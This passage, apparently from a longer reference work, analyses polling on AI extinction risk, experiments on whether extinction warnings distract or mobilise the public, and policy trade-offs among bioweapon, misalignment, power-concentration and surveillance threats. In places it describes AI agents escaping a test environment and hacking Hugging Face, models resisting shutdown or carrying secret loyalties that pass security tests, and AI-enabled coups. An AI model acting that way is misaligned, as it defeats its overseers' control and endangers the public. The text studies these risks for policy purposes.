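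The experiment was too small to be sure of that. Each version went to about 333 people, and in groups that small a difference of up to about 7 percentage points can easily arise by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, a pollster needs about 1,570 people for each version, so even two versions would need a slightly larger sample than The Argument's. The experiment also shows only how much the wording matters, not which wording is best. If "AI will cause human extinction" gets 30 per cent and "AI systems that people cannot control will cause human extinction" gets 40, the pollster has learnt that the two figures are not interchangeable, but not which of them, if either, is the public's true opinion.

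### Pairing threats with policies

Answers about threats are most useful to lawmakers when they can be linked to support for particular measures, but existing polls rarely allow this. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Such standards could require tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons, resists shutdown, or has been given secret loyalties by its owner. A respondent could support the requirement because of any of these threats, so legislators can't tell from the result what the standards should cover.

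Questions about the pace of development are similar. In Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, but its speed could worry people for almost any reason. The available answers matter here too. When Politico offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose to slow down and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Apparently, many people who support a pause when the only alternative is to continue would choose a slowdown if it were offered.

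A better design would pair each threat with a measure that acts mainly on that threat. For bioweapons, this might be a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must check their customers' orders. If people who fear bioweapons support the rule much more than other people do, that is some evidence that the fear drives their support. If 80 per cent of both groups support it, the rule is popular for another reason, perhaps because it sounds sensible and has no drawback for the respondent. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 per cent thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and agreement that high leaves little variation for any particular fear to explain. Each question should therefore mention a drawback of the measure.

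The pairing works less well for people who fear a threat but distrust its remedy. Someone who fears a surveillance state may oppose a government licence for advanced AI because the government would issue it. Low support for a policy is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about the threat. Most respondents will also be hearing of the measure for the first time, so their answers may change once they discuss it with someone who disagrees.

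### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is an illustration written for this reference, and no polling firm has used it. It combines several of the methods so that the answers from one can help check for the weaknesses of another. Questions 1 and 2 come before any list. A randomly chosen half of the sample answers question 3 in numerical order, and the other half answers it after question 6. Comparing the two halves shows how much thinking about the four threats changes the estimate for extinction.

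| No. | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are the two most important issues facing the country? | Own words |
| 2 | What is the worst harm, if any, that you think AI could cause in the next 20 years? Who or what would cause it? | Own words |
| 3 | How likely is it that AI will cause the death of every human being in the next 20 years? | No chance; less than 1%; 1 to 10%; 11 to 50%; more than 50%; don't know |
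| 4 | How likely is each of these in the next 20 years? (random order) **A.** Someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon, and it kills at least a million people. **B.** AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, people cannot stop them, and at least a million people die. **C.** A small group uses AI to take control of a major country, and nobody can remove it. **D.** The government of a major country uses AI to watch people and steer their opinions, and organised opposition becomes impossible. | As for question 3, once for each |
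| 5 | If it did happen, how bad would each of these be? | 0 (not bad at all) to 10 (as bad as anything could be), once for each |
| 6 | Which of the four worries you most? | A; B; C; D; two or more equally; none; don't know |
| 7 | Would you support or oppose each of these rules, even if it made products and public services more expensive? (random order) **A.** Companies that sell synthetic DNA must check every order for dangerous sequences. **B.** Before releasing an advanced AI system, its developer must prove to independent testers that people can shut it down. **C.** Nobody may secretly change the instructions of AI systems that the army or the police use. **D.** The police and intelligence agencies need a court order to track a person with AI. | Strongly support to strongly oppose; don't know, once for each |

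A pollster could report the results for each threat in one line, giving the share of respondents who think it at least 11 per cent likely, its average severity rating, the share who worry about it most and the support for the matching rule. The answers to question 4 can be compared directly for A and B, which have the same death toll, and for C and D, which both concern power in one country. Comparing A with C is harder, because a million deaths and a permanent dictatorship have no common measure. Question 5 shows only how respondents themselves compare the two.

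The four items also leave out gradual disempowerment, which has no attacker and no obvious moment when it happens. Some respondents may describe it in question 2, but it would be hard to put into one sentence that a respondent could judge in ten seconds. Before using the questionnaire, a pollster should ask a few dozen people to explain each item in their own words. If many of them describe B as a terrorist using AI, the wording has failed to separate the threats.

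## Whether extinction warnings distract people or move them to act

Critics of extinction warnings make three complaints and often mix them together. Some say the warnings distract people, because those who hear that AI could end humanity worry less about the harm AI already does. Others say the warnings do not move anyone to act. The warnings may also confuse people, if they cannot tell whether the danger meant is a bioweapon attack, a rogue AI or a dictatorship.

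Any of these complaints could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence. A warning could prompt mass protests by people who fear different dangers, or explain the causes clearly and still not persuade anyone to sign a petition. To test for distraction, researchers can compare the worries of people who have and have not seen a warning, and track which risks get laws, grants and research time. To test for mobilisation, they have to look at what people do after seeing a warning. To test for confusion, they have to ask people who have just read one what they think would cause extinction.

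### The argument that extinction talk distracts

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on the day it appeared. They accepted that progress in AI might have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but thought other risks were just as important and much more urgent. They thought the phrase "risks from AI" suggested an autonomous agent, and argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same harm much sooner. They also pointed out that the industry leaders who had signed were the people best placed to use AI to accumulate wealth and power, and that the rules those leaders proposed would strengthen their position.

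Lazar and colleagues argued that signatories who think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres, while those who think the danger depends on a further scientific advance should deal with the more urgent harms first. They assumed that most signatories held the latter view. That assumption is weaker now that researchers such as Hubinger think extinction is possible within a decade, but the argument still applies to those who hold such views and keep building the systems.

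*Nature*'s editors joined the critics in 2023 with an editorial which concluded, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Neither that conclusion nor the reply by Lazar and colleagues explains how the distraction would happen, but Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can draw in a whole field. Richards and colleagues compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, on which societies spend little because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They grant that talk of rogue superintelligence makes policymakers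 notice AI safety, but fear that it could backfire.

Extinction warnings don't necessarily take attention from other AI risks, even though attention is limited. They might take it from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people who had never thought about AI to notice its other harms too.

These critics want people to notice harms that include two of the four threats, power concentration and authoritarian manipulation. Richards and colleagues list mass surveillance and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments, and Lazar and colleagues fear power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations. Part of their complaint is therefore that people who hear "extinction" think of a rogue AI and overlook both threats. A warning that named them might avoid this criticism.

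### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants came from Prolific, a service that recruits people for paid research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

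Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group that saw none. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic risk, another only about its immediate harms to society, and a third only about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix probability with severity, the same ambiguity that "concerned" has in opinion polls, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment used all three measures. The table gives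 the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
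| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven entries in the last four rows are positive, but they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. The only effect on immediate harm that remains significant after the correction is an increase. People who had read about extinction thought AI was slightly more capable of causing everyday harm too. In the third experiment, every group also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

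The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Bias or job losses may have seemed less serious to people who had just read about the end of humanity. The effect did not appear in Study 3, where the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2, but not a very small drop. The studies differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement.

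Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, went further and called the finding "rather definitive". The finding is strong evidence of how five headlines immediately affect survey answers, but participants read the headlines once, and two years of coverage might affect people differently. Hoes and Gilardi also emphasise bias, misinformation and job losses as the present harms, so their results don't settle whether a warning about rogue AI makes people worry less about a dictator using AI.

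One reader of the essay thought the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in the subject, because committed people on both sides dismiss each other's worries. Another noted that the finding doesn't rule out the reverse effect, in which talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction.

### Legislators, funders and researchers

Survey answers are a poor test of Richards and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about institutions. A voter can become more worried about bias and extinction at the same time, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, arguing that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

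Narayanan has since given up both versions of the argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his reasons. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought events had not supported the second claim either. Since President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, he had seen many cases in which campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because he had argued the opposite in public, but examples of mutual benefit don't show what either group would have achieved without the other.

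In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety. They selected these from nearly 2,800 results, which they found by searching two large databases and adding papers cited in or citing 11 influential ones. They then sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems modifying themselves or resisting correction, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete technique for reducing a risk.

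Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three drawbacks in equating AI safety with existential risk. It may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. These fears are reasonable, but a count of papers does not test them. If anything, the count weakens the distraction argument, because extinction cannot have displaced much other work in a literature that contains so little about it.

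Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is weak evidence on that point too. They finished their search on 1 November 2023, five months after the 22-word statement, and peer review is slow, so most of the papers must predate the surge of interest in extinction. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The division between practical and existential research also depends partly on how they label it. For example, they file research on agents whose goals differ from human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", although people who fear extinction regard that research as central.

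Kasirzadeh answers two objections to a broader idea of safety. The first is that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, as with aircraft inspection, which developed over decades of learning from failures. This reply is reasonable for most harms but weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. The second objection is that talk of extinction focuses attention and funding. She replies that this focus becomes harmful when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, though whether it has done so is disputed.

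In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked instead at the research that does discuss existential risk. They searched the same two databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many compared AI and humans as rivals, left "artificial general intelligence" poorly defined, or calculated probabilities and dates for events that nobody knows how to model. Structural risk was nearly absent, since almost none of the papers considered the material and political conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, energy, investment and the power of large companies.

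Bareis and colleagues conclude that this literature misdirects policy. They argue that resources spent on one imagined future "inevitably" come from another future or from a present problem. As evidence of its influence, they cite a 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Her speech shows that politicians heard the warning, but not that they dropped anything else because of it. A government can also respond to such a warning by increasing its total spending on AI.

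Bareis and colleagues' criticism of the 81 papers is stronger, though their search partly determined the result. They searched for terms such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which are more likely to find papers about a takeover. They also searched before Kulveit and colleagues published their account of gradual disempowerment, which is about economic and political conditions throughout. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside these databases. To test directly whether extinction warnings distract institutions, researchers could follow the same funders and committees for several years before and after 2023, and compare what they did about surveillance or bias with what similar bodies did where extinction received little attention.

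### Tests of which messages mobilise people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the risk of extinction seriously and want strong regulation, but think talking about extinction is a bad way to get it. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint made by critics who fear distraction. They work for organisations that include the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, and they openly aim to mobilise people. They had already decided to start from everyday concerns, based on earlier Seismic surveys, so the message test was a check on their own plan.

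A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, keeping in mind actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from giving every message a high mark.

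Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and those about children also did very well, with little variation among the three. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth of six. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so a catastrophe with a recognisable means of killing people was more persuasive than existential risk. That fits the idea that naming a cause helps, but three messages on each theme are too few to establish it, since one badly received message can lower a theme's average, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health.

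The method measures only the relative appeal of messages, so one that comes last can still persuade many people. The test had no control group and no record of what respondents did afterwards, so it cannot show that any message moved anyone to act. The focus groups give reason to doubt that even the winning message would do so. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

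Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. Psychologists have evidence for all three tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI. They also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when the 22-word statement appeared but remained very rare, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered suicides linked to chatbots. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and a poor measure of lasting political commitment.

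They hope that campaigns on everyday harms will produce rules, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic risks. But they admit that such campaigns might produce only age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about bioweapons or misaligned agents.

### The response of September 2026

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, which is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that such a message "struggles to capture attention". But they also predicted that a bold message about death would first attract notice and then be dismissed. Their argument therefore depends on how many people joined a campaign, gave money or changed their vote, and whether they were still doing so months later.

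A useful early sign would be the share of voters who rank AI among their top two issues, which was 6 per cent in The Argument's poll. A lasting rise to 15 per cent after September would cast doubt on the prediction. A brief rise followed by a return to 6 per cent would support it.

Even a lasting rise would be hard to credit to the extinction warning alone. Lichtenberg said the post succeeded because people were already angry about data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues had similarly described AI as part of a wider set of grievances about modern life. Everyday complaints may have prepared people to listen to the warning. If so, it is a mistake to treat the two kinds of message as rivals.

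Tests from the preceding weeks fit that reading. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which participants used a dial to register their reactions to each message as they heard it. The argument for safeguards that worked with men and women of both ideologies began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to OpenAI's escaped agents and the hack of Hugging Face, and finally to future catastrophes. However, focus groups are small, and the same argument would have to be tested without the catastrophes to learn whether they added anything.

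The post did have one visible effect on behaviour. Hubinger and Marks, who both worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of it. This does not contradict the results of Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on the general public. They note that people in AI safety, who were moved by early warnings of mortal danger, may be unusual.

### What an hour of argument can do

A headline or one-line message gives people little reason to change their minds. At Harvard University on 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard a longer case from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*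 compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The mean rose by only 6 points, because 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. The effect depended heavily on what people already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
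|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it shows little except that estimates did not rise. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. This may be because they now understood the argument, or because they had heard only one side, from its best-known advocate.

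These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov put the same statement to American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40 per cent did. The study had no control group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. Although the survey was anonymous, some participants may have raised their estimates because that was plainly the talk's message. Nobody checked later whether the change lasted or whether participants acted on it.

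Two other small studies tested written explanations. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent reported becoming moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether an article has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. Field gave AI experts readings about safety and measured their opinions before and after. Their concern rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. Together with the Harvard results, this suggests that arguments for extinction risk persuade newcomers more easily than specialists, though none of the three studies measured action.

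### The missing test of confusion

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether people can identify the causes of AI catastrophe after reading an extinction warning. The closest results concern broader distinctions. Hoes and Gilardi found that participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups, so people distinguish extinction from biased software, but they might still treat a terrorist's virus and a misaligned agent as one problem.

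When Gruetzemacher and colleagues had voters rate 18 risks, the likelihood ratings for cyberattacks and the collapse of reliable information were correlated with those for economic harms such as a financial meltdown. Experts' ratings did not group these risks in the same way. Voters evidently have some structure in mind, but the correlations don't show whether they know who would cause each harm, since someone can understand that a hacker and a market crash are different and still fear both equally.

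An experiment could fill the gap with about 1,560 people, divided at random into four groups of 390. One group would read a news item about AI that mentions no danger. The other three would read that experts think AI could end humanity, in versions of equal length:

- a warning that names no cause;
- a warning that someone could use AI to create and release a deadly pathogen;
- a warning that AI systems could pursue goals nobody gave them and that people could not stop them.

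Groups of this size would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between, say, 50 and 60 per cent correct answers.

Participants who read a warning would first explain in their own words who or what would cause the extinction, then choose an answer from a list. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) provides suitable options because it sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. The researcher would add "the article did not say", the correct answer for the warning that gives no cause. If most readers of that version chose "the AI itself", they would have supplied the cause themselves, as Newport did with Hubinger's warning.

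*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) contains another set of options. In that study, AI models chose the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe from the four headings that Hendrycks and his colleagues used in 2023, which include malicious use and rogue AIs. These options would be less suitable here because "malicious use" covers both AI help with making bioweapons and authoritarian manipulation.

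A wrong answer about the article could reflect careless reading, so all four groups should also do a task that does not depend on the article. They would read about a few measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing whether an AI system accepts being shut down. They would then say which measures would help against an attacker whose AI obeys him and which would help against an AI that obeys nobody. If the group that read the warning that named no cause did worse than the group that read about no danger, the warning would have confused them. If both groups did equally badly, people would have been confused already, and the warning would merely have failed to help.

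Finally, each participant who read a warning could write one sentence telling a friend what the article was about. A second group would read only those sentences and try to name the cause. This would measure how much of a specific warning is lost when people pass it on.

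## Where the remedies for the threats agree and where they conflict

The four threats call for different remedies, and different people have to carry them out. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder a terrorist whose AI obeys him, but it would do nothing about an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers. An off switch would help against that system, but it wouldn't help against a dictator's AI if only the dictator could use it.

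| Threat | Main remedies | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon uplift | Screening of DNA orders; tracking of dangerous materials; limits on what models know or will explain about pathogens | DNA suppliers, laboratories, AI developers |
| Misaligned agents | Alignment research; tests before release and before use inside the company; the ability to shut systems down | AI developers, independent testers |
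| Power concentration | Audits for secret loyalties; several suppliers of AI to the state; oversight of governments and AI firms | Legislatures, courts, armed forces, company boards |
| Authoritarian manipulation | Privacy law; court orders for surveillance; independent media; election safeguards | Legislatures, courts, election officials, the press |

Most of these measures are compatible. A country can both screen DNA orders and require court orders for surveillance. The conflict is over the role of government. People usually want the state to restrain others when the threat is bioweapons or misaligned agents, but when it is power concentration or authoritarian manipulation, they want limits on the state itself, or on a company that has become as powerful as a state.

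Remedies for a single threat can also conflict. Developers can remove knowledge of pathogens from a model or train it to refuse questions about them, but scientists need the same knowledge to design vaccines and recognise dangerous DNA sequences. A developer could offer the full model only to approved laboratories, but someone would then have to decide which laboratories to approve.

### Five common proposals

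The table below shows whether each proposal would likely increase or reduce each threat. Nobody has measured these effects, and most depend on details that a short proposal leaves out.

| Proposal | Bioweapon uplift | Misaligned agents | Power concentration | Authoritarian manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open-weight models | Lowers | Lowers, but hampers outside research | Raises | Could go either way |
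| Put development in one project | Lowers | Unclear | Raises | Raises, if one government runs it |
| License developers | Lowers, if the licence requires biology tests | Lowers, if it requires tests of control | Could go either way | May raise |
| Slow development | Lowers | Lowers, if rivals slow down too | Lowers, if nobody is exempt | Little effect on existing tools |
| Monitor users | Lowers | Lowers slightly | Depends on who is watching whom | Raises |

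Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control at that moment. They can't recall the model or restore safeguards that a user has removed. Keeping the weights private makes it harder to get a model's help with a pathogen, and lets someone switch off a model that turns out to be misaligned. But everyone else then depends on the few companies that hold the weights. A government that wants to control what its citizens read can pressure those companies more easily than thousands of people running their own copies. Open models can also help such a government, because it can use one for surveillance without a developer who might refuse.

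Merging all advanced AI development into one national project would end the race between the firms that joined, so they would have less reason to skimp on safety tests. Terrorists would also have fewer sets of model weights to steal. However, there would be no competitor to expose a mistake in the project's approach to alignment, other countries might speed up in response, and the people in charge would have abilities that nobody else could match. In an international project, governments could check one another, but that protection would be weak if all the computers were in one country, whose government could seize them in a crisis.

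The effect of a licence depends on its conditions. A regulator could refuse one to a developer whose model helps with pathogens, resists shutdown or has a hidden loyalty to its maker. But the power to refuse would also give the regulator leverage over the developer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might serve the public good at first and restrict speech later.

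Slower development would give DNA suppliers time to install screening, researchers time to work on alignment, and legislatures time to write rules. It would do little about a government that already has all the surveillance software it needs. A law that slowed private companies but not the army, or every company except one with friends in government, would give the exempt group a lead and so raise the risk of power concentration. If only the most careful developers slowed down, the least careful would take the lead.

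Monitoring works against bioweapon uplift because an attacker may reveal a plan over many conversations. To notice this, a company has to keep and search its users' conversations. A government that obtained the records would also learn what journalists and opposition parties were asking, drafting and planning. But monitoring can also target people in power. A log of the orders that generals and company executives give to AI systems, kept where they can't delete it, would make a coup harder to prepare in secret.

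Because a proposal can lower one threat and raise another, two people with the same p(doom) may disagree about whether it makes the world safer. In an invented example, two people both put the total at 8 per cent. The first assigns 6 points to misaligned agents and 2 to a permanent dictatorship, and the second does the reverse. If a single national project would halve the risk from misaligned agents and double the risk of dictatorship, the total would fall to 3 + 4 = 7 per cent for the first person but rise to 1 + 12 = 13 per cent for the second. If both counted only extinction as doom, dictatorship would drop out of the sum, and both would see the project as an improvement. Extinction framing can therefore favour centralised control by leaving out its main danger.

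### Resilience and nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat this conflict as a central dilemma of AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and to remain under human control. They write that defending against a superintelligence requires concentrating power and controlling the technology centrally, while defending against people who use AI for terrorism or to undermine democracy requires the opposite, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. They doubt that policymakers can find a compromise.

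Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They argue that nonproliferation can't last, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. It is also brittle, because a society that relies on keeping a model secret has no other defence if someone steals the weights. Concentrating development in a few companies creates further weaknesses. Only those companies' researchers have the access they need for some safety work, and a flaw in one model can expose every product built on it. Worms in the 2000s similarly exploited the fact that so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

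Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can recognise misuse. An attacker trying to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask the model to summarise social media profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful on its own, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Access to the user's search history could help it judge, but would also expose private data to theft. They would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters to stop fraud and in checks on materials and DNA orders to prevent bioweapons.

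Narayanan and Kapoor propose four groups of measures, and they think the first three would help whatever happens with AI. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds up expertise in government and requires transparency from developers. The third includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. The fourth, which includes open model releases and competition between several regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

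This last recommendation is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed its mind about open releases could stop only future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe because forecasters have no similar past events or precise models to base them on. But anyone who encourages open releases despite the danger they describe must think that danger fairly unlikely, whether or not they put a number on it.

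Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. One of their reasons is that organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. The agents that OpenAI lost control of in summer 2026 fit this view poorly, because they hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before anyone had trusted them with such responsibilities. The damage was far from catastrophic, though, and the incident supports another of their claims, since better security at the target would have helped whether the intruder was a human hacker or a misaligned agent.

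A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but rejects their reasoning. It argues that impacts that are gradual at first need not stay gradual. It also argues that defenders need AI quickly, because it is abnormal and their adversaries are getting it too, and that the West must keep control over its direction. The essay supports wide use of AI for defence, but also a concentration of power among Western countries that Narayanan and Kapoor would hardly welcome. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, points out that the case against restricting AI does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Someone can therefore accept that case in full and still want strict election safeguards.

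The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers fail to foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They also argue that controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They estimate that rivals and open-weight models catch up with the best systems within months.

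The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan regard pre-release testing as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time. A few months might be enough to fix a critical flaw in software, though probably not to build a system that screens every DNA order in the world. They also concede that governments have neglected resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. That is a fair explanation of why restriction appeals to politicians, but it is also an objection to relying on resilience, because governments may never build the defences.

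### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) details the danger that most worries critics of centralised control: advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a state. It describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that pass the army's security tests and later act for their maker. Or a few insiders could have sole access to superhuman abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking, and use them to gain power step by step. All three depend on systems more capable than today's, and no such coup has taken place.

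They propose that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The audits would also help against misalignment. A model with a secret loyalty and a model that has accidentally developed a hidden goal both behave well until misbehaving would serve that loyalty or goal, so the same techniques might expose either. But many people want AI to be obedient because they fear losing control of it, and a plotter needs obedient AI too. To be safe against coups, a military system has to refuse some of its commander's orders. Its designers then have to decide which ones, and a system that can refuse an illegal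 order might also refuse a legal one by mistake.

Sharing access to the strongest model creates a similar tension. If three companies, a legislature and a court's technical staff can all use it, a president has no monopoly on it, but more people could leak it or misuse it, for example to develop bioweapons. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing access with selected parties, which need not involve publishing the weights. Someone can therefore oppose both a government monopoly and unrestricted release.

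In the LessWrong discussion of their work, one commenter argued that a human coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because plotters who have replaced their human helpers with AI must trust it with the takeover and have few people left to watch it. The same commenter noted that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment worked, since the systems would have seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the orders. If the first point is right, preventing coups also reduces the risk from misaligned agents, although people usually list the two dangers separately.

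### Whose control

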